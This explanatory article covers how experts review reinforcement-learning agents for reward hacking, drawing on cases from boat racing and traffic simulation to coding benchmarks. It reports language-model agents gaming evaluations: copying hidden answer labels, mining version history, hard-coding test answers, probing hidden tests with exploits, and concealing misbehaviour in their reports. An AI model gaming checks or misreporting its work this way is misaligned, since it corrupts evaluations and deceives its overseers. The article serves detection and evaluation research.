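# Expert Human Review of Behaviour Learned by Reinforcement Learning

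## What is expert review, and why is a high score not enough?

In expert review, people who know an AI agent's domain inspect its behaviour or results. Expert review is part of evaluation, where developers and outside testers find out what an agent can do and decide whether to rely on it. It is particularly useful for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because they can reach high scores in ways nobody intended.

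In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. This training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Programs that play games or control robots have such policies, and so do agents built on large language models, which first learn from vast amounts of text and then get better at skills such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning.

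The standard example of what can go wrong is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a computer boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

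The points in CoastRunners are a proxy reward, which is a score used in place of what the designers want, usually because it is easier to measure. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A strategy that does this is called "gamed", and the opposite is called "sound". The step-by-step record of one attempt is a trajectory (for a language-model agent, a transcript). Anyone viewing the CoastRunners trajectory can immediately see the reward hacking, which is not visible in the score.

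Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it doesn't have to find the final goal unaided. These rewards changed which policy was best, so the agent got more reward by circling than by racing. Human players are scored the same way, yet OpenAI remarks that the vast majority of them would try to complete the course. Unlike the agent, which had only the points to learn from, they already have an idea of what a race is.

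### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write π for a policy. Each trajectory yields a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of the policy, J(π), is the return it earns on average. Let J₁ be the value according to the proxy and J₂ the value according to the true reward, meaning what the designers really want. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if that set contains two policies π and π′ such that

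J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite order, so a learner that moves from π to π′ raises its proxy score but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The table compares two of the robot's policies and adds a second owner, invented for this comparison, who values the attic at 3 and the other rooms at 1 each.

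| Policy | Proxy value | True value for the first owner | True value for the second owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the two policies wrongly for the first owner and correctly for the second. For the second owner, it would not reverse any other pair of cleaning plans either, because the attic outweighs the other two rooms together. The proxy scores are 1 and 0 for both owners, so an evaluator who sees only those scores cannot tell which owner the robot works for. More test runs would measure the scores more precisely but would not reveal the owner.

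Two runs can also get the same score when their true values differ. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two accepted runs by language-model agents that earned the same reward on the same data-matching task. One agent worked out its answer from the files it was given, while the other downloaded the hidden answer labels and copied them into the required format.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions partly at random), a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant across policies or if both rank every policy identically. This rules out a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and still safe over that set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for finite sets of policies in corrected form. Apart from a degenerate case, every reward then has at least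 one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, but a given designer may not have found it.

The definition covers only whether a reversal is possible, so a hackable proxy may still train a good policy. It also does not measure how much damage a reversal would do. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theoretical work on misspecified objectives typically fails to distinguish suboptimal from catastrophic performance. They propose comparing the outcome of deploying an agent with what would have happened without deployment. Even among outcomes worse than that baseline, they distinguish minor harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, from disaster. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to examine what an agent does, but it cannot replace that examination.

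### What the expert adds

The evaluator lacks the true-value column, and an expert can fill in part of it. The expert knows what the task is for, including what no one thought to write into the score. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this gap with another household robot. Its designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but its reward penalises visible clutter, so the robot may learn to hide things under tables. Anyone who has kept house can see this problem, but fewer people can spot a similar one in a hospital or a large codebase.

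Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has succeeded, because that depends on what the task was for. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. This is a good result for a researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward, but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. They place the flip at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished professionals and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Reward Hacking Detection* accordingly calls for domain expertise and a clear statement of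 the task's intent. All the tests that reviewers can apply start from that intent.

*AI models can cheat on evaluations* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets aside whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules. The evaluator's intent matters instead, because if the agent solved the task in an unintended way, the evaluation may not measure what its makers think it does.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that how an agent succeeds matters because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a loophole may vanish when the setting changes slightly. Some people object that evaluators have no business dictating how an agent succeeds, which the paper says confuses evaluation with deployment. This seems right for evaluation, but the objection still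 has some force. If the shortcut would work equally well in real use and harms nobody, the expert may have to admit that it is sound.

### Behaviour, outcome and grader

A reviewer can inspect what the agent did, the result it produced, or the reward or automated grader that scored it. An automated grader is a program, such as a set of software tests, that scores an attempt without human judgement. For the boat, the behaviour is the circling, the result is the unfinished race, and the reward is the points for targets. A verdict on one of these does not apply to the others.

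An agent can achieve a good outcome while behaving badly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline or shop customers under a written company policy. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes involved a violation, such as a breach of company policy or a false statement to the customer. The researchers analysed 131 cases by hand, but an AI judge identified the violations, so the exact range depends on the judge's accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues point out that scores can also hide differences between failures, since a coding agent receives the same mark whether it fails through a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of the code.

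Sometimes the grader is at fault, and working on the agent won't fix that. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returned only empty responses was marked as successful on these tasks. It therefore passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. Graders can also be too harsh. When Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks, they found errors or ambiguities in 25. After they dropped those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models solved a task five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

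The remedy depends on whether the problem is in the agent or the grader. If one agent has gamed a task, the evaluator can discard that attempt or reject that policy. But if the grader is broken, the score of every agent it has marked is in doubt, including agents that did the task honestly.

### Review as a test with two errors

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing a gamed or unsafe strategy, and a false rejection is turning down a sound one. Reviewers can avoid all false rejections by passing everything, or all false acceptances by rejecting everything, so a reviewer's record means little unless it covers both sound and gamed strategies.

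Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an evaluator checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. Such deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so false alarms do little harm and the evaluator should focus on not missing any deletions. Someone who wants to estimate how much a behaviour affects success has to control both errors, or the estimate will be biased. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), from CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers and reducing their false positives after people have checked what they flag.

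Expert review usually comes after the automated checks and before the release of a policy that people will use or a measurement that others will trust. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) treat reading transcripts as quality control to complete before anyone interprets the results. Often an AI model called a monitor reads the trajectories first and flags suspicious ones, so that people can focus on the doubtful cases.

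The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. They have good reason to check, because every model in the institute's analysis of its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat some of the time. The institute adds that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports, but it cannot be certain because reviewers who miss cheating do not know they have missed it.

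### Review is not training feedback

People also judge agents' behaviour during training, which is easy to confuse with expert review. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. In the usual method, people rate or compare attempts, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the reward. Krakovna and colleagues find this appealing because it is often easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify one. But they also note that the learned reward may differ from what people want, and that the agent can then exploit the difference, for instance by learning to look successful to its judges.

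In the notation above, feedback for training changes J₁, the quantity that the agent learns to increase, while review for evaluation leaves J₁ unchanged and assesses how well the finished policy does on J₂. A human judgement that enters the reward becomes part of the proxy, so training rewards the agent for exploiting any flaws in that judgement. A judgement made after training has not been exposed to this pressure. But if developers retrain an agent until reviewers stop objecting, the reviewers' verdicts become a training signal, and their approval becomes weaker evidence that the policy does well on J₂.

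### Who counts as an expert

Three kinds of people can be considered expert reviewers. One is the domain practitioner, such as a doctor or a software maintainer, who knows what good work looks like and understands the consequences of mistakes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a classic finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is valid where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. This finding supports relying on a practitioner's judgement in familiar situations, but gives less support when an agent does something no practitioner has tried.

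Practitioners may also know little about the system they are reviewing. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. Teaching consultants helped develop the evaluation criteria and reviewed the chatbot's answers, but they found the criteria hard to design because their knowledge of AI was limited.

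The task designer knows the intended solution, which helps reviewers judge whether a solution is legitimate. CAISI found that its AI reviewers kept flagging legitimate solutions as cheating, particularly in security puzzles, and that they became much more reliable once they had the designers' write-ups. But designers are badly placed to notice false assumptions in their own tasks because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, these tend to involve details that never occurred to them. The OpenAI researchers who put CoastRunners in a racing benchmark had made such an assumption.

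An evaluation specialist understands the agent's tools and instructions, the limits on its running time, and how the grader reaches a score. The specialist is the reviewer most likely to notice that a transcript is incomplete. Zheng and colleagues stress that a transcript omits information such as how the grader's inputs were produced, so a reader may see an attempt to cheat but be unable to tell whether it affected the score. The specialist usually cannot judge whether a treatment is wise or a piece of code is worth maintaining, and cannot decide how much risk is tolerable. Kirgis and colleagues would put the question of risk to the organisations that deploy the agent, whose customers and regulators determine what counts as a failure.

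## How can a reviewer tell a sound strategy from a gamed one?

A reviewer who knows what a task is for may still be unsure whether a particular trajectory achieved it. No one has published a complete procedure for deciding this, but six tests recur in research on reward design, evolved electronics and the evaluation of language models. Each test catches gamed strategies that the others miss, but can mislead a reviewer who relies on it alone.

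### Three high-scoring strategies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, while a learned policy controlled the acceleration of a car on the ramp. The researchers wanted short journeys, but in one version of the experiment they rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small neural networks merged the car, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

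An invented example shows how stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 80 km/h, so the average is 80. If it stays on the ramp, it never arrives, but the other nine travel at 100 km/h and the average over all ten is 90.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an older attempt to build an oscillator from ten transistors, without capacitors. An oscillator is a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal. An evolutionary algorithm chose the wiring by repeatedly varying and recombining the designs that scored best, so, like reinforcement learning, it depended on a score. The score rose as the output came closer to 25 kilohertz and fluctuated less. Because early trials had failed to produce any oscillation, Layzell also gave credit for a strong output,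 even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably, apparently by picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them.

In a hypothetical software case, an agent has to write a program that calculates the postage for any parcel, and ten automated tests check the program. The agent writes a program that stores the correct postage for the ten test parcels and returns zero for every other parcel.

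| Test | Car that stays on the ramp | Circuit that picks up radio waves | Program with hard-coded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: did the agent achieve what its designers wanted, by a measure outside the reward? | No, the average journey takes longer | No, an oscilloscope shows no stable oscillation | No, the postage for new parcels is wrong |
| Route: did it succeed in the way the task was meant to test? | No, it avoids the merge | No, it amplifies a signal made elsewhere | No, it looks up the answers |
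| Constraints: did it respect the stated limits and the obvious unstated ones? | It broke no stated rule, but a car should reach its destination | It broke no stated rule, but an oscillator should make its own signal | Only the instructions can show whether it broke a stated rule, but the program should work for any parcel |
| Robustness: does the strategy survive when the loophole is closed or the environment changes a little? | No, stopping loses its advantage once journey time counts | Probably not, since it needs a nearby source of radio waves | No, ten different test parcels would defeat it |
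| Hidden costs: did the agent shift costs onto something unmeasured? | Yes, onto the passengers on the ramp | Yes, onto anyone who uses the circuit elsewhere | Yes, onto customers and whoever has to repair the program |
| Account: does the agent's report match what it did? | It gives no report | It gives no report | Only if the agent discloses the list |

### Outcome, route and constraints

All three strategies fail the outcome test, but the test is seldom so easy to apply. Pan and colleagues had a formula for the true reward, so they could calculate that journeys were getting longer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses the same traffic simulation, notes that the journey times of cars waiting on the ramp grow without limit. Outside a simulation, someone has to choose a measure that the agent was not trained on and collect the data. Bird and Layzell did this with an oscilloscope, which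 shows how a voltage changes over time.

This step is needed even when the proxy has tracked the true reward well in the past. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the two were strongly correlated and reward hacking occurred anyway. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies, covering traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. A reviewer who has approved a small version of an agent therefore can't assume that the larger version behaves the same way.

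The route test is mainly useful when the task is an exam that agents could pass by finding the answers. NIST gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real codebases. Some agents searched the repository's version history and found information about later versions of the code. The bug may still be fixed correctly, so the outcome test would miss the problem.

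Constraints are harder to judge because designers leave so many unstated. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that satisfy the letter of a task while violating its spirit, sometimes by doing things their developers had thought impossible. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system for optimising real traffic whose designers assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. A capable agent might find one and use it. Any traffic engineer would object to this, even though no rule forbids it.

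Almost any constraint looks obvious after an agent has violated it. Reviewers can guard against this hindsight bias by writing down the constraints they expect before they read the trajectory. A constraint they add later may still be valid, but they should explain why a competent person would have respected it without being told.

### Closing the loophole

If a strategy works only because of a flaw, removing the flaw should make it fail. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models using internet search to look up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent. The drop shows that the original scores depended on a resource the evaluators had not meant to provide, but it is not an exact measure of cheating, because some of it could reflect the loss of legitimate reference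 material.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* proposes a systematic way to measure how much a score depends on weaknesses in the evaluator. The method is to make a change that should not affect the quality of the work, such as reformatting a language model's answer or fixing a bug in a robot's simulated physics, and see whether the score moves. A score that reflects real quality should stay about the same, while a large drop suggests that the agent was benefiting from a weakness in the evaluator. The comparison is valid only if the change leaves the substance of the task intact, so the method also checks for this.

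A reviewer can compare scores before and after a correction to the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Suppose that correcting the physics cuts this robot's distance from 10 metres to 1, and that of a robot that walks from 8 metres to 7. The reviewer needs the walking robot as a control, because without it they could not tell whether the correction had removed a loophole or made the whole task harder.

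Bird and Layzell's genuine oscillators show why a control matters. When the researchers replaced the transistors in a typical one with nominally identical parts, its frequency changed by up to 30 per cent. The circuit was fragile but did oscillate, so a reviewer who treated every fragile strategy as gamed would have wrongly rejected it. Whether such fragility is acceptable is an engineering question that depends on where the circuit has to work.

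A failed robustness test can also suggest the wrong cause. Some of the oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged, which suggested that they depended on it. Yet when the researchers set up the circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed if they set its switches in a different order, which pointed to some initial condition, such as stored charge. Circuits in earlier experiments used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as an electrical path to zero volts, and stopped working when it was disconnected.

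Robustness can also distinguish gaming from ordinary failure, which the outcome test cannot. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated office task in which an agent checks orders against delivery records. The agent's score is the proportion of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score without doing the work by removing orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence.

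Kezendirane compared three scripted attempts at six orders. Each scored 1.0 although only half of the orders were correct. One attempt removed three unfinished orders from the list, and another marked three unfinished orders complete. In the third, the agent tried all six and made honest mistakes in three. Kezendirane then repaired the suspected manipulation in the final state and recalculated the score. Restoring the missing orders, or removing the unsupported completion marks, lowered the scores of the two gamed attempts to 0.5. The honest attempt still scored 1.0 because there was no manipulation to undo.

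The postage program raises the same problem. New test parcels would expose its list of answers, but they would also expose an honest mistake in a formula. Kezendirane points out that SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, even though its own report attributes most of the gap to failures that were not deliberate. A programmer can usually identify hard-coded answers by reading the code, because a list of ten parcels looks nothing like a formula with a wrong constant.

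### Hidden costs and the agent's account

An agent can meet its target by moving the damage to where nobody measures it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They call this an error of scope, because the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. In other cases, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights, or it measures the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. A reviewer can therefore look outside the measured area, after the measured period ends, and at the considerations that have little weight in the score.

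People may disagree about whether an outcome should count against a strategy. In the epidemic simulation of Pan and colleagues, based on data from Austin, Texas, the more capable agent tightened social-distancing rules earlier than the weaker one and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The researchers still count the case as misaligned, because their true reward included political cost and strict rules might provoke unrest when there were no visible signs of infection. An epidemiologist could reasonably call the same policy good public health. More data about the agent would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the policy should achieve.

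Language-model agents usually report on their work, and reviewers can compare the report with the trajectory. A mismatch is serious even if the work is acceptable, because people rely on reports when they do not have time to check the work. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat.

But a truthful report doesn't guarantee honest work. In Kezendirane's office task, the agent that had removed the unfinished orders could truthfully say that everything on its list was complete, while the agent that had made honest mistakes overstated its accuracy. A reviewer who had only the two reports would have suspected the second agent instead of the first. Disclosure still matters. If the agent explains that the postage program handles only the ten test parcels, the program remains useless for other parcels,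 but nobody will install it by mistake.

### METR's definition of cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol includes a working definition of cheating that combines several of these tests and applies to METR's own set of software tasks. The definition mattered because the estimate of the model's abilities varied greatly depending on how METR treated attempts that counted as cheating.

The definition begins with behaviour by which the model "improves evaluation performance". This describes an effect without mentioning what the model intended or understood, so read literally it would exclude a failed attempt to cheat, although METR usually marks cheating attempts as failures. Kezendirane reports attempts and successes separately: in one set of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt at manipulation, and 12 of those raised the score. An evaluator can concentrate on the 12 when correcting a score, but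 should count all 14 when deciding how far to trust the agent.

The definition counts "exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment" as cheating, even if nobody thought to prohibit it. In one of METR's examples, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. A reviewer has to know how the environment was supposed to work to call something a bug, so they may need help from the task's designer.

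The other way is "adopting strategies disallowed by the task". This is the easiest part to apply when the instructions explicitly prohibit a strategy, but it helps little when they do not.

The definition ends by contrasting both with "solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". The word "expected" includes unstated constraints, and the expectations are evidently the evaluator's. The contrast also leaves open the difficult case of a model that works out the correct answer and then looks at the hidden solution to confirm it. The model has solved the task but broken the constraints, and a reviewer would have to judge whether it would have submitted the same answer without looking.

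METR's definition works well for the postage program if the instructions ask for a general solution. It fits the merging car poorly, because the simulator had no bug to exploit and the car's strategy wasn't forbidden, since no rule required it to merge. The fault was in choosing average speed as the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives a broader definition that covers the car, referring to an "unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly" without being the intended behaviour. But the requirement that the strategy be unexpected seems unnecessary, since hard-coded answers no longer surprise anyone who reviews code written by AI. METR's definition is better suited to deciding whether an attempt at a well-designed task should count, but when the reward itself may be wrong, reviewers have to examine the reward.

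### Checking the reward itself

An expert can find some flaws in a reward before any agent has exploited them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for this purpose and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined in detail.

The simplest check is whether the reward function ranks two trajectories the way people would. Almost everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for both trajectories in nine of the publications, and in seven of them the crash earned more. This can easily happen when the reward function gives points for progress. If a car gains 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, then crashing after 5 kilometres earns 2 points,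 while staying parked earns none.

A further check reveals how much risk a reward permits. Let G be the total reward for a trajectory and p the probability that a trip ends safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good, according to the reward, when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose that a completed trip earns +1, a crash −9 and staying put 0. The equation becomes 0 = p − 9(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. Driving therefore earns more on average than staying put whenever the risk of a crash is below 10 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, for instance, it earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average. Few people would get into a car that crashed on one trip in twenty, so the penalty is too small, though it may have looked severe to whoever chose it.

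More generally, if the penalty for a crash is c points, the reward favours driving at any risk below 1/(1 + c). To rule out driving at a risk above one in 10,000, the designer would need a penalty of 9,999 points. Knox and colleagues also convert the risk threshold into distance per crash, which is easier to compare with human driving. At a risk of 10 per cent, there are nine successful trips for each crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and the crash happens halfway, there is one crash every 95 kilometres.

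By a rough estimate from accident statistics, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues accept that real-world standards do not apply to it.

One argument for lenient crash penalties is that an agent crashes often while it is still learning, so a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use a small penalty at first and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. In either case, the designer has to state the final reward, and the expert can check it.

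A reviewer can check an agent's observed behaviour for a loophole by editing the trajectory just enough to remove the undesirable part, then comparing the two rewards. If the original trajectory earns more, the reward probably contains a loophole. In the invented highway example, letting the tenth car merge lowers the average speed from 90 to 80, so the reward was encouraging the car to stop. For the postage program, the reviewer might compare the list of answers, which passes all ten tests, with a general formula that has one small error and passes nine.

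Knox and colleagues also look for shaping, which means rewarding behaviour the designer thinks will help, rather than rewarding results. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it. One penalised lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Failing any of the checks described so far indicates a definite problem.

The remaining four checks give only warnings. A reward may omit something that matters, such as passengers' comfort, or count the same damage twice. Its designers may have adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved well, as happened in all eight cases where researchers described their process to Knox and colleagues. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and conditions used for the tuning. Finally, a publication may not describe the reward and the task completely. Only one of the ten publications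 that Knox and colleagues studied in detail described both completely.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the checks are difficult to do by hand. It argues that nobody can manually verify that a reward never encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and it calls for automated methods that generate critical scenarios. The paper is right that manual checks cannot be complete. An expert who compares ten pairs of trajectories learns nothing about a pair that nobody considered, and few people would have thought in advance of a car that waits on the ramp forever. But the checks can still reveal serious faults with little work. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and seven published rewards failed that check.

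### Why novelty is not a test

Krakovna and colleagues argue against rejecting strategies just because no human expert would use them, since the ingenuity that produces exploits also produces inventions. A learning algorithm searches for whatever earns a high reward. That search can lead to a valuable and unexpected discovery, like AlphaGo's Move 37, if the specification is right, but it leads to an exploit if the specification is wrong. A reviewer therefore cannot tell which of the two a strategy is by how strange it looks.

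A better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so improving the agent can make its behaviour worse. This happened on the highway, where only the larger networks stopped the car. But Pan and colleagues also saw the opposite in Riverraid, a video game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points, so both the proxy and the true reward rose. Some agents in the same game earned a high proxy reward by finding a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

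The radio circuit shows that a result can be both an exploit and an invention. It was useless as an oscillator, and an engineer who had ordered one should reject it. But Bird and Layzell, who were interested in how new senses evolve, valued it as only the second device they knew of that had constructed its own sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution. A reviewer who rejects a strategy for one purpose may want to record how it worked, in case someone else has a use for it.

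### Disputed cases

Reviewers disagree about brute force, or trying one possibility after another until something works, because it is both crude and effective. In a security exercise, for example, a four-digit code might protect a file, and the designer might expect the agent to find a flaw in the lock. An agent could instead open the file by trying all 10,000 codes. That strategy is sound if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent could break into such a system, since a real intruder could do the same, but the success is misleading if the exercise is supposed to measure skill at finding flaws. Making the code too long to guess by brute force would show whether the agent can also find flaws.

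Brute force directed at the grader is easier to condemn. An agent that submits guesses until the grader accepts one may learn nothing about the problem, and its strategy would fail in real use, where there is usually no grader to confirm the right guess.

A route that was permitted but unintended is harder to judge fairly. The agents that searched the repository's history on SWE-bench Verified were using an ordinary programming tool, and a developer who consulted old versions of the code would be doing good work. But the results were misleading because the history contained information from after the bug was fixed, which a developer facing a new bug would not have. NIST does not limit cheating to violations of explicit rules, and it adds that such loopholes effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. That is a good reason to discard the result and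 repair the task, but a weaker reason to call the agent dishonest, especially if nobody told it that the history was off limits.

When instructions are ambiguous, a reviewer can find it hard to tell a shortcut from a misunderstanding. An agent told to "make the tests pass" might reasonably conclude that passing the tests is the whole task. METR believes the exact wording of instructions can influence how often models cheat, so a cheating rate partly reflects how the evaluator wrote the task. A reviewer can rerun the task with the intent spelled out. If the agent then solves the problem properly, ambiguity is a plausible explanation for the earlier shortcut. If it takes the same shortcut again, the original wording probably wasn't the cause.

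Whether the agent's intent matters depends on what the reviewer has to decide. NIST can ignore intent because it is concerned with whether a measurement is valid. Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward. The objection is persuasive for the car on the ramp, because the car had no concept of a journey's purpose.

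That argument is less persuasive for language models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that exploited scoring bugs showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. Their answers are not direct evidence of what caused the behaviour, and Kezendirane concedes that labels based on actions alone cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. But the distinction matters to developers, because clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misunderstood the task, whereas an agent that understood it and cheated anyway needs different training or closer supervision.

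## Which parts of an agent's behaviour should reviewers see?

The six tests help only if the reviewer sees the part of the behaviour where something went wrong. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second takes about 18.5 hours to make a million, and an expert who watches for ten minutes sees fewer than one in a hundred of them. The method for choosing those ten minutes therefore limits which faults the expert can find.

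### Random clips, top scores and unusual actions

Random sampling best shows what an agent usually does. It also lets a reviewer estimate how often a behaviour occurs, which is hard with methods that favour certain moments. But it easily misses rare behaviour. If 2 per cent of an agent's actions are attempts to look up the answer, a reviewer who picks 20 actions at random has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none of them.

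Reviewers could instead watch the highest-scoring episodes. This makes sense when cheating scores higher than honest work, as it did in CoastRunners. It is less useful when the grader only passes or fails an attempt, because an attempt that passes by cheating gets the same score as one that passes honestly. Reviewers would also miss dangerous behaviour that lowers the agent's score.

A search for anomalies turns up mostly harmless actions, and it can miss an agent that cheats constantly, because cheating is normal for that agent. To address these problems, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of runs, such as those of several language models on the same benchmark, and looks for actions that one group takes more often than the others.

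First, a language model summarises each action without the details of the particular project, so that two searches for a function in different codebases look alike. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. For each group g and each point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − the average of f(p) over the other groups,

where f measures how densely a group's actions cluster around that point. If one model's density is 6 and those of three others are 1, 2 and 0, the difference is 6 − 1 = 5. Finally, the tool suggests an order of review that favours large differences and avoids showing the same kind of action repeatedly. A person decides whether the behaviour is a problem.

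The method exposed a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software projects. The original code was still in the version history, and MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for searching that history and copying what it found. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent.

Such searches look innocent in isolation. Zhong and colleagues showed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 one from another benchmark, and the model flagged it as suspicious only when also given the bug report that the agent was meant to be working on.

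They then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives averages for Commit0, ImpossibleBench (whose tasks cannot be solved honestly) and SWE-bench.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

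Hodoscope was between 6 and 23 times as fast as random sampling. Comparing groups helped a great deal on ImpossibleBench but hardly at all on the other two benchmarks, where most of the speedup came from the rest of the ranking method. The counts cover only the group already known to contain the exploit, so a reviewer who did not know which model to suspect would have to go through several lists.

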